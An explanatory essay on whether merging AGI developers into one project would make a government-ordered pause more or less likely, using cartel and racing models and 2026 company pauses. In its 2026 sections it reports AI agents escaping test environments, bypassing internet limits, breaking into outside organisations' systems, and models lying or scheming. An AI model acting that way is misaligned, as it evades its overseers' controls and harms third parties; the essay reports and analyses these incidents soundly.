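# Would centralising AGI development make a government pause more or less likely?

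## What do "centralising AGI development" and "a government pause" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, and definitions vary in how much capability they require. According to the government-technology site MeriTalk, the 2024 annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". That description overlaps with superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best human experts in every important field.

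Nearly all developers, the organisations that train the most capable models, are companies. In the United States the main ones in late 2026 are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. In China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu.

A lead is the time by which one project or country is ahead of its nearest rival. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted in The Business Times article *‘Beyond our control’*. He put the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months in general, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated six to seven months, and thirteen to fourteen if Chinese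 developers could no longer learn from American models and methods soon after they appear. These figures are all estimates, but they give a sense of how much a delay of weeks or months would matter.

The first stage of building a model is pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and other data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that data well. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) describes pre-training as the most expensive and time-consuming stage, and the one in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Pre-training needs many chips running together for a long time and has a definite start date, so it is the natural stage to postpone. Later stages refine the model for particular uses and still add capability, so halting pre-training does not stop progress completely.

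### One project or several

A project is one developer, or several merged under one leadership, that has its own authority to start and stop training. Centralising means reducing the number of projects that train a country's most capable models to one, by merging them or closing all but one. This usage follows *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. They use "western" to mean mostly American, and they treat Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, as effectively a US company because most of its data centres are in the United States.

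Davidson and Hadshar defined centralisation more precisely in the online discussion of the note. One commenter argued that very heavy regulation should count as centralisation, since a single body would decide who may train which models and when. An author replied that they meant only cases where "there's just one project doing pre-training". Rules that enforce safety practice or control access to new training runs did not count, because several organisations would still hold the technology.

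The commenter had a point about how much power such a regulator would have, but the narrower definition is more useful for a question about pausing. If every government able to stop several companies counted as having centralised them, centralising would make a pause easier by definition. Under the narrow definition, a country could centralise and still have a competitive AI market. Davidson and Hadshar describe a version in which one project does the pre-training and safety testing, and must then share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which adapt them and sell access.

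### How far a government can be involved

The degree of government involvement in AGI development is separate from the number of projects. When involvement is light, officials leave the important decisions to company heads and boards. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this arrangement "Light-Touch". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers extinction a likely result of building superintelligence soon, and they doubt that governments will stay so detached once AI systems matter to national security. Axios (2025) used the same phrase for the approach in Washington, where neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate the industry much. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 went a little further. Developers that joined it agreed to let outside evaluators into their laboratories,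 according to *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece in Townhall.

Under licensing, a developer needs an authority's permission before it trains or releases a model. Amodei has asked Congress for something close to this. In Mathur's summary of his proposal, government agencies or licensed third parties would test new models, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they judged the risk unacceptable. Licensing is a strong form of oversight, which here means government power to inspect, license or stop developers that the government does not run.

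Governments can also pay for AI without running the companies that make it. A defence ministry that buys aircraft from several manufacturers has great influence over them but doesn't manage them, and AI contracts could work the same way. In a public-private partnership, the government and companies both contribute resources to a shared programme. One example is the Genesis Mission, a federal initiative that applies AI to science. Several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing power to it, according to Townhall.

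In the most centralised version, the government runs a single project itself, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Barnett and Scher analyse a "US National Project" in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to establish control over AI development worldwide. They describe the plan in order to make it less dangerous, but they reject it. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for public control on the grounds that a technology this destructive cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs.

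Most of this range is compatible with several competing projects. Davidson and Hadshar expect the US government to involve itself heavily in AGI for national security reasons, and they name defence contracting and public-private partnerships as ways to do so without a merger. Even under public ownership there could be several projects, because a state could own three AI companies and let the management of each decide when to train. Conversely, the government could close or merge projects until only one remained, and leave that one largely in private hands. Davidson and Hadshar think full nationalisation is possible but looser arrangements are more likely.

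The phrase "Manhattan Project" tends to hide this difference because it suggests a single state laboratory. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made it the first of 32 recommendations that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as MeriTalk reported. A forum post, *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), quotes the Commission as proposing "broad multiyear contracting authority" for the executive branch, with funding for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies". Public money would have gone to a number of firms, and nothing in that wording required them to merge. Such a programme would have made racing to AGI official policy without creating a single chain of command through which the country could stop.

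The White House later compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project too. The historian Adam Tooze objected in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project") that the original was a model of state-led industrial policy, whereas businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest lead today's AI effort.

### Four kinds of pause

A pause is a deliberate halt to training or using more capable models, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met. People use the word for measures that vary widely in severity.

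The mildest form of pause is to hold back a release. The developer has built the model but does not sell it, or restricts who may use it, while testing continues. Anthropic held back some advanced models in 2026 because they had not met its standard for systems of that strength, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. It separately limited the use of one model inside the company. Holding back a release gives the public some protection, but the developer's own capabilities can keep growing, so ChinaTalk does not count release delays as slowing development.

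Delaying a training run intervenes earlier, before the more capable model exists. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its makers intend). Amodei said he would extend the delay if the safety and security work had not gone well enough by January. The delay was partial, because smaller research projects continued, and UA.News reported that Amodei admitted these would make up some of the lost time.

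An industry-wide slowdown covers several developers at once. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". A slowdown need not halt anything completely. Governments or companies might limit the computing power used for training, or restrict the use of AI to automate AI research. Some versions do include a pause in the strict sense. Amodei, for example, wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest model to help build the next one.

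A moratorium stops frontier development altogether, usually until a demanding condition is met. Barnett and Scher's "Halt" would be global and might last decades, until the field was justifiably confident that it could proceed without catastrophe. In November 2026 the Arizona congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

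The public argument is hard to follow without these distinctions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also announces the training delay and asks for laws to slow the industry. These positions are consistent if he is rejecting a general moratorium. The Business Times reported that he wanted the US government to have the power to halt development temporarily for safety reasons.

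That last proposal concerns a government pause, meaning one that a government orders or carries out. Anthropic's delay was a company pause, which Anthropic chose and could end at any time. If there are several private developers, a government pause requires the government to order them to stop and the developers to obey, whereas with one state-run project the government would be ordering its own project to stop.

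### Where the question comes from

Davidson and Hadshar discussed whether centralising would help or hinder a pause as a side issue in a research note. Forethought published the note, which it labelled as rough, on 3 December 2024, two weeks after the Commission's report. Davidson and Hadshar compared one American project with several on three counts: how hard the competitors would race, how far power would concentrate, and how well the developers could protect their models from theft. They concluded that it is "very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad". They tentatively guessed that it would do net harm, because a single project would concentrate so much power. They also thought that how well a project was designed mattered much more than whether there was one project or several.

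One author later restated this view in the discussion with a qualification, saying that two projects were probably better than one but probably also better than six, and that further conversations had left the author more worried about racing. The verdict rests partly on Davidson and Hadshar's estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below ten per cent. Someone who puts it much higher has reason to care less about concentrated power and more about whether anyone could stop in time.

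The paper discusses pausing under the heading of racing with China. A merger would pool American computing power and might lengthen the American lead, and a country with a longer lead is better able to stop at what the paper calls the crucial time, between human-level and superintelligent AI. But the paper also warns, in two sentences, that centralising might make the United States less likely to pause then, even with a longer lead, because a project founded to beat China would be politically harder to slow down.

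A commenter countered that stopping one project could be much easier than stopping many, since fewer people would need convincing, and an author agreed. The commenter added that the government might easily pause all the projects without centralising them if it regulated and oversaw them closely enough.

The warning and the reply could both be right, because they are about different things. Davidson and Hadshar's warning was about the willingness to pause, or how likely the relevant decision-makers are to want a pause when the evidence calls for one. The commenter was talking about the ability to pause, or how likely a pause is to take effect and hold once those decision-makers want it. Barnett and Scher make a similar distinction. They urge governments to build an "Off Switch" now, meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery for halting AI development, although they see too little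 political will to use it.

Suppose the evidence calls for a pause. The chance of a lasting, intended pause is then *W* × *A*, where *W* is the probability that the decision-makers want one and *A* is the probability that it takes effect and holds if they do. As an invented example, let *W* be 0.5 and *A* be 0.4 with several developers, which gives a chance of 0.2. If a merger doubled *A* to 0.8 but halved *W* to 0.25, the chance would still be 0.2. With *A* at 0.8, the merger would make such a pause more likely only if *W* stayed above 0.25. Close oversight of several developers, the possibility the commenter mentions in brackets, would be better than the merger if it could bring *A* near 0.8 while *W* stayed at 0.5.

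## Why would one project be easier to stop than several?

Barnett and Scher oppose a national project to centralise American AI development, but they write that it might make later efforts to slow or halt development simpler, because fewer developers would have to coordinate. They therefore expect it to raise the ability to pause (*A* in the last section). With fewer developers, fewer decisions can go wrong on the day the pause starts, and fewer rivals have a reason to cheat while it lasts.

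### Counting decisions

Suppose a government orders *n* developers to stop training, and each obeys in time with probability *p*. If their decisions are independent, all of them stop with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.8, a single project stops with probability 0.8, while five developers all stop with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. For all five to stop with probability 0.8, each would have to obey with probability of about 0.96.

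The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that developers decide independently. They see much the same evidence and would receive the same order. If one shared cause determines every decision, such as an accident that alarms everybody or a penalty that no company could survive, the probability that all five developers stop is *p*, the same as for one developer. If a shared cause determines their decisions half the time and they decide separately the other half, the probability that all five stop is about 0.56 when *p* is 0.8.

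Dependence between the developers' decisions can also make a complete pause less likely. A developer that sees four rivals stop has more to gain by carrying on. In the extreme case, the five developers take turns refusing, with exactly one refusing each time. Each developer still stops 80 per cent of the time, but a complete pause never happens.

A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note mentioned a related problem, the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone and disagree about whether they should, the most optimistic of them is likely to go ahead. The least worried developer therefore decides whether a voluntary pause is complete. A merger replaces several judgements of the danger with one, though that one could still be the most optimistic.

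The calculation also counts a partial pause as a failure. On average, four of the five developers stop, which is the same 80 per cent as with one project. The single project stops completely four times in five and otherwise carries on. With five independent developers, at least one carries on about two times in three, but all five almost never do. A merger is therefore an advantage only if a partial pause is worth much less than a complete one. That seems likely when the leading companies are a few months apart, since any one of them could soon build what the others had agreed not to.

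### A pause as a cartel

A pause that has begun can still fail if companies cheat. Companies that agree to hold back are in much the same position as members of a price cartel. All of them do better if everyone keeps to the agreement, but each does better still if it alone breaks it. Economists study cartels as repeated games, in which the fear of losing future profits keeps members in line.

Let the paused industry earn a profit of 1 in each period, shared equally, so that each of *n* developers gets 1/*n*. A developer that secretly trains a better model takes the whole profit for one period. The others then find out, everybody resumes competing, and profits fall to zero for good. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of a unit of profit one period from now. Keeping to the pause is worth

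(1/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1 / [*n*(1 − δ)].

Cheating is worth 1. The pause holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which gives

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two developers need a δ of at least 0.5 to sustain a pause, and five need at least 0.8. As the number of developers grows, each one's share of the paused market shrinks, but the reward for cheating stays the same.

If the cheating goes unnoticed for *k* periods, the cheater collects 1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹, which equals (1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ). The condition becomes

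δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The table shows both calculations. The last column shows how many whole months of hidden cheating a pause could survive if developers valued each month's profit at 95 per cent of the previous month's.

| Developers | Probability that all stop (independent, *p* = 0.8) | Lowest δ if rivals notice after one period | Longest survivable cheating at δ = 0.95 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
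| 1 | 0.80 | no condition | no rival to cheat |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 13 months |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 7 months |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 4 months |

A monthly δ of 0.95 is very impatient by ordinary business standards. At an interest rate of 3 per cent a year, the monthly δ would be about 0.9975, and an agreement among five rivals could hold even if cheating went undetected for more than seven years. The condition becomes hard to meet only because δ must also account for the chance that there is no next period. A cartel can nearly always expect another year of sales, but a developer that reached superintelligence during the pause might keep its advantage for good, and the threat to resume competing would then not deter it. The cartel analogy is therefore weakest when superintelligence is within reach, which is also when a pause would matter most.

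The assumption that profits fall to zero after the pause collapses probably makes cheating look too attractive, because developers might expect a renewed race to end in disaster. If each counted the race as a loss of 1 per period, five rivals would need a δ of only 0.4 to sustain the pause. But the same fear makes it harder to believe that they would restart the race to punish cheating.

Real developers are also unequal. One with a share *m* of the paused market needs δ ≥ 1 − *m* to keep to the pause, so a company with 5 per cent of the market needs at least 0.95. This assumes that the company could capture the rest of the market by cheating, which a weak laggard may be unable to do even if it has a motive to try.

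Finally, the analogy assumes that nobody outside the group enforces the agreement. Members of a price cartel cannot sue a member who cheats, but a government could fine or shut down a developer that broke an official pause. The cartel condition therefore describes voluntary pauses best, and applies to a government pause to the extent that the government cannot detect or punish violations.

### How rivalry affects risk-taking

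*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to build the first AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind a rival's success, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

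They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Take the case where teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

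*s* = μ/(*en*),

or total safety if that number is above 1. With more teams, each one is less likely to have been winning already, so it has less to lose by taking a risk. When μ and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

In this example, disaster is more likely if teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. The chance is then 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk was always lowest when teams knew no one's capabilities, not even their own.

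More teams mean more danger, with one exception: when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that a weak one wins. With μ at 5 and enmity (*e*) at 0.5, the formulas give a 3 per cent risk for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. If the teams knew each other's capabilities, the risk would instead be about 10 per cent for two and 22 per cent for five, because the leader of a larger field usually has a close rival. The exception doesn't weaken the case for merging much, because at that level of enmity five teams become safer than two only once the risk has already fallen to about 5 per cent.

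Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging groups to merge would be the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. Splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

The model isn't direct evidence about pauses, because somebody always builds the AI and the teams choose only how carefully. It is evidence that having fewer rivals relieves the pressure to hurry, which should make a pause easier to accept. A lone team in the model would choose total safety, since it would win regardless, but that result assumes that the team sees the danger clearly and has no other reason to rush. Merging all the American companies would not produce a lone team if a Chinese project was close behind.

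The finding about knowledge can be reconciled with the cartel condition, under which rivals must be able to see cheating quickly. In the model, the harm comes from knowing how strong each team is, whereas a pause requires knowing whether anyone is training. Inspectors could confirm that no large training run was under way without telling each company how far the others had got.

### Models from 2026 that include slowing down

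Recent models let developers choose their speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers companies that each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The period runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time. A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by more than a certain amount, which Gan calls a hurdle. For one of *N* racing companies the hurdle is

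*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ (kappa) measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning the prize. The first term grows with *N* because each company counts only one *N*th of the danger that its speed creates. The second grows because there are more rivals from whom to take the prize. Under a common rule that sets one research share for everybody, the hurdle is just *r*.

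In Gan's example, two companies spend 11 per cent of their computing power on capability research and finish in about 28 months, with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. Three companies spend 50 per cent and finish in 18 months, and the risk rises to 75 per cent. Four or five companies spend 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the risk is 81 per cent. The common rule cuts capability research to 0.06 per cent of computing power, which is close to a pause. Development then takes 69 months, and the risk falls to 6 per cent.

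If *N* is 1, the racing hurdle also falls to *r*, so a single company in this model behaves exactly as several would under a common rule. A merger could produce the near-pause, but so could regulation that bound every company.

These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model so that three companies would produce that risk. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan also gives each company its own fixed supply of computing power, so the model doesn't describe a merger that pools several companies' chips. Gan reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) instead divided a fixed pool of resources among companies and also found that fragmentation shifts effort towards speed.

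In Gan's model, if one of the three companies drops to the near-pause level, the other two slow from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is about 27 per cent of what the common rule achieves, so one company's restraint helps, but rather less than its one-third share of the industry would suggest. Anthropic showed this kind of restraint when it delayed a training run.

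Rivals don't always respond to a company's caution by slowing down. For small changes, Gan finds that they slow down only if the commercial prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each company would have without winning it, which is three times for three companies and fifteen times for five. A cautious company's rivals are therefore more likely to speed up in a crowded industry. A general promise to slow down would not hold in this model either, because each company would gain by breaking it.

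Competing firms may still pause. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can choose any speed from zero to full racing at every moment. The outcome depends on how far the leading firm's capability is above a safety threshold that rises over time. When the firms are level, both pause if capability isn't too far above the threshold, and both race if it is further. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favour restraint. A government might therefore get two firms to pause largely by changing their expectations. But the model has only two firms, and it may be harder to convince each of five firms that the others will pause.

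*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two states and identifies how harmful superintelligence would have to be for a moratorium to serve each state's own interest.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines hidden cheating between two rival countries, though companies would face the same problem. Both countries pay for monitoring, either may secretly resume development, and the other restarts if it finds out in time. That threat is believable only if the strategic value recovered by restarting outweighs the expense and added danger. At the start of Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, although a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

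With the cartel payoffs above, Gan's condition requires the chance of catching a cheat in time to be 1 − 1/*n* for *n* rivals, which is 50 per cent for two and 80 per cent for five. With more rivals, inspectors must watch more sites and be more reliable at each one.

A pause between rivals becomes harder to maintain over time if they keep adding chips, because a country that cheats can then catch up faster. In Gan's example, the trailing country would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. A domestic merger would remove this problem between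 American companies, but not between the United States and China.

### Is every extra project another risky draw?

Another argument for fewer projects, which applies even without rivalry, is that each project adds a chance of building a misaligned AGI. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems. The commenter believed that destroying humanity would be easier than protecting it with similar resources, so one bad draw would do more harm than a good draw could repair. At the commenter's illustrative risk of 5 per cent per draw, five independent draws would have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one misaligned system. The commenter wanted one controlled process that would inspect each system, use the aligned ones for alignment research, and stop drawing until the odds improved.

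The arithmetic again relies on developers failing independently of one another. They use similar methods, so if those methods fail for one developer they may well fail for all, and the number of developers would then matter less. One project can also take the same risk many times by training one model after another. A merger reduces the number of times the risk is taken only if the merged project trains fewer new models than the separate companies would have.

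Gan's model of competing companies somewhat supports the argument. In its main version, an extra company adds no danger of its own at a given speed. If every company instead brings a fixed amount of danger, as in the urn, each may race less hard once there are more than three. Total risk still rises with each added company up to five, the largest number Gan calculated.

Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that going from one project to two or three might not be harmful overall. She was more worried about a misaligned system with no equals than about one alongside powerful aligned systems. Davidson went further and suggested that "one good apple saves the bunch", because one responsible developer might find and share a way to align advanced AI, or show by experiment that standard training produces systems that seek power. It might also work out commercially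 viable safety practices, which would leave its competitors with no excuse for not adopting them.

The commenter gave these three achievements a 75, 30 and 20 per cent chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk, and doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors.

Davidson's argument matters for a pause because convincing evidence can give separate developers a shared reason to stop at the same time. Several developers are harder to persuade than one, but it is also more likely that at least one of them will find the evidence and publish it. If five developers each had an independent 40 per cent chance of doing so, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. A single project would have only a 40 per cent chance, and might be able to keep an alarming result secret.

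The commenter later wrote that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that customers, including the commenter, had used them anyway. One of the authors agreed that this was evidence against relying on the market, but did not expect an ordinary government-led project to do much better. Davidson had claimed from the start only that the good apple would win for the next few years. He thought the balance could easily reverse once superhuman AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

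Another participant thought that a centralised project would be better able to investigate a warning sign. If its researchers saw early hints of scheming (an AI hiding its real aims), they could study the problem before continuing. This participant thought that close oversight of several companies might achieve something similar but would be much harder, especially if most of the technical talent stayed at the companies rather than joining the overseer.

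### What a merger leaves in place

Davidson and Hadshar point out that teams could still race each other inside a single project. Their leaders might compete for chips, promotion or credit for a discovery, and each could have reasons to present their own team's work as too valuable to interrupt. The *p*ⁿ calculation would then apply to teams instead of companies, but teams, unlike rival companies, share a management that can cut off their computing power. How much of an advantage this is depends on how the project is organised, and Barnett and Scher leave open whether a national project would be one "mega-project" or an umbrella over several distinct ones.

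New developers may also appear. Davidson and Hadshar note that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market has room for a second project. Pausing the only existing project would make entry even more attractive, since the newcomer would have no active domestic competitor. One commenter guessed that even if every leading developer agreed to stop, open-source developers and others would reach the same level in only one to three years.

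The government would therefore have to find and stop newcomers to keep the project the only one. Barnett and Scher say it could prohibit projects that refused to comply by using many of the measures that would enforce a short-term pause, such as tracking and controlling advanced chips. A government with those powers could already do much of what is needed to stop several existing companies, so some of the gain in *A* that people attribute to a merger would come from the enforcement that a merger requires.

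Staff are harder to control than chips, because researchers keep what they know even if a government closes their company. They can also leave to start a rival, as a group of OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic in 2021. If the only lawful project in the country paused, researchers who disagreed would have no domestic competitor to join, though some might go abroad or start again in secret. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility of requiring employees of AGI projects to report foreign travel, which might slow the spread of secrets but wouldn't stop anyone from resigning. Few of those who left would have time to build a rival project during a pause of a few months, but they would during the decades-long halt that Barnett and Scher have in mind.

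## What happened in 2026 when competing AI companies tried to slow down?

The models in the last section suggest that competing developers will slow down less than all of them would like. Before 2026 there was little real-world evidence to compare with this prediction. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that none did. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed work on their most capable AI models. Because both acted voluntarily, the year is better evidence of how rivals behave without compulsion than of how they would respond to a government order.

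### What OpenAI held back

Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed security incidents. In July 2026, agents it was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the training pause lasted two weeks and covered work to prepare new models for release. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

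Before the incident, OpenAI already required safeguards during development for any system with "Critical" capability, meaning that it could open unprecedented routes to severe harm (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). Under such a rule, the need for restraint depends on what the model can do, regardless of what rivals are doing.

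The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Within five days OpenAI announced it would stop all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, so the pause had no fixed end date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, later acknowledged that the pause had set the company back against its competitors, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

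On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

### What Anthropic held back

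Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during testing. It then halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

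The postponement of pre-training from November to January had no comparable trigger. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern prompted it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic had already told investors that it had "recently" put off pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month. It disclosed this in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public.

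Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that, alongside the delay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than a hundred others. It also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt.

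The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. It gives researchers two weeks to study a new model before it influences the next one. It probably slows development only a little, since staff can keep working with the previous model.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. At that pace, the six-week delay would hold back as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. But Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Even if those capabilities arrived a full six weeks later because of the delay, that would be between 6 and 12 per cent of the extra time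 he described.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming that the delay happened. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* wondered whether the company had simply finished pre-training one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead after such a public statement. Tech Trenches gives a better reason to believe there was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

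Independent evaluators could eventually settle such doubts. Anthropic has let METR examine internal data and interview staff, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators employee-level access. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have not fully kept this promise because they have intellectual property to protect. Under the cartel condition, rivals can sustain a pause only if they would notice cheating soon enough. In 2026, the companies had no reliable way to check each other's announcements.

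### What the others did meanwhile

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, as 9to5Google reported, within days of OpenAI's second pause. Google released four frontier Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google said the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding ability. In September, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, had publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down.

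The releases don't prove that Google ignored the call. A company can release models it trained months earlier while postponing its next training run, and Anthropic did much the same. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, as Tech Trenches points out. But Google did not announce a training delay, as Anthropic and OpenAI had, so both had reason to fear falling behind.

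Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not endorse the call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because customers won't buy a dangerous product. He distinguished between refusing to build better cars, which he opposed, and refusing to sell faster ones before they are safe. Meta had followed this rule by delaying its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat (September 2026). Zuckerberg's argument works best for harms that customers notice and can avoid, and less well if the danger lies in training and internal use, which customers never see, or falls mainly on people who did not buy the product.

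These differences help show how far developers' decisions depend on a shared cause. Between 21 July and 18 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's list of incidents. OpenAI suspended much of its training, Anthropic suspended some, Meta held back a model and Google kept releasing new ones. These similar warnings made most of the companies more cautious, but at different times and to different degrees. The incidents varied in seriousness, and one that frightened everybody equally might have produced a more uniform response.

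### Why companies waited for each other

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for dangerous capabilities, once committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this commitment and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The leading companies are so close together that none of them may have such a lead. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and its later delay went beyond what the revised policy required.

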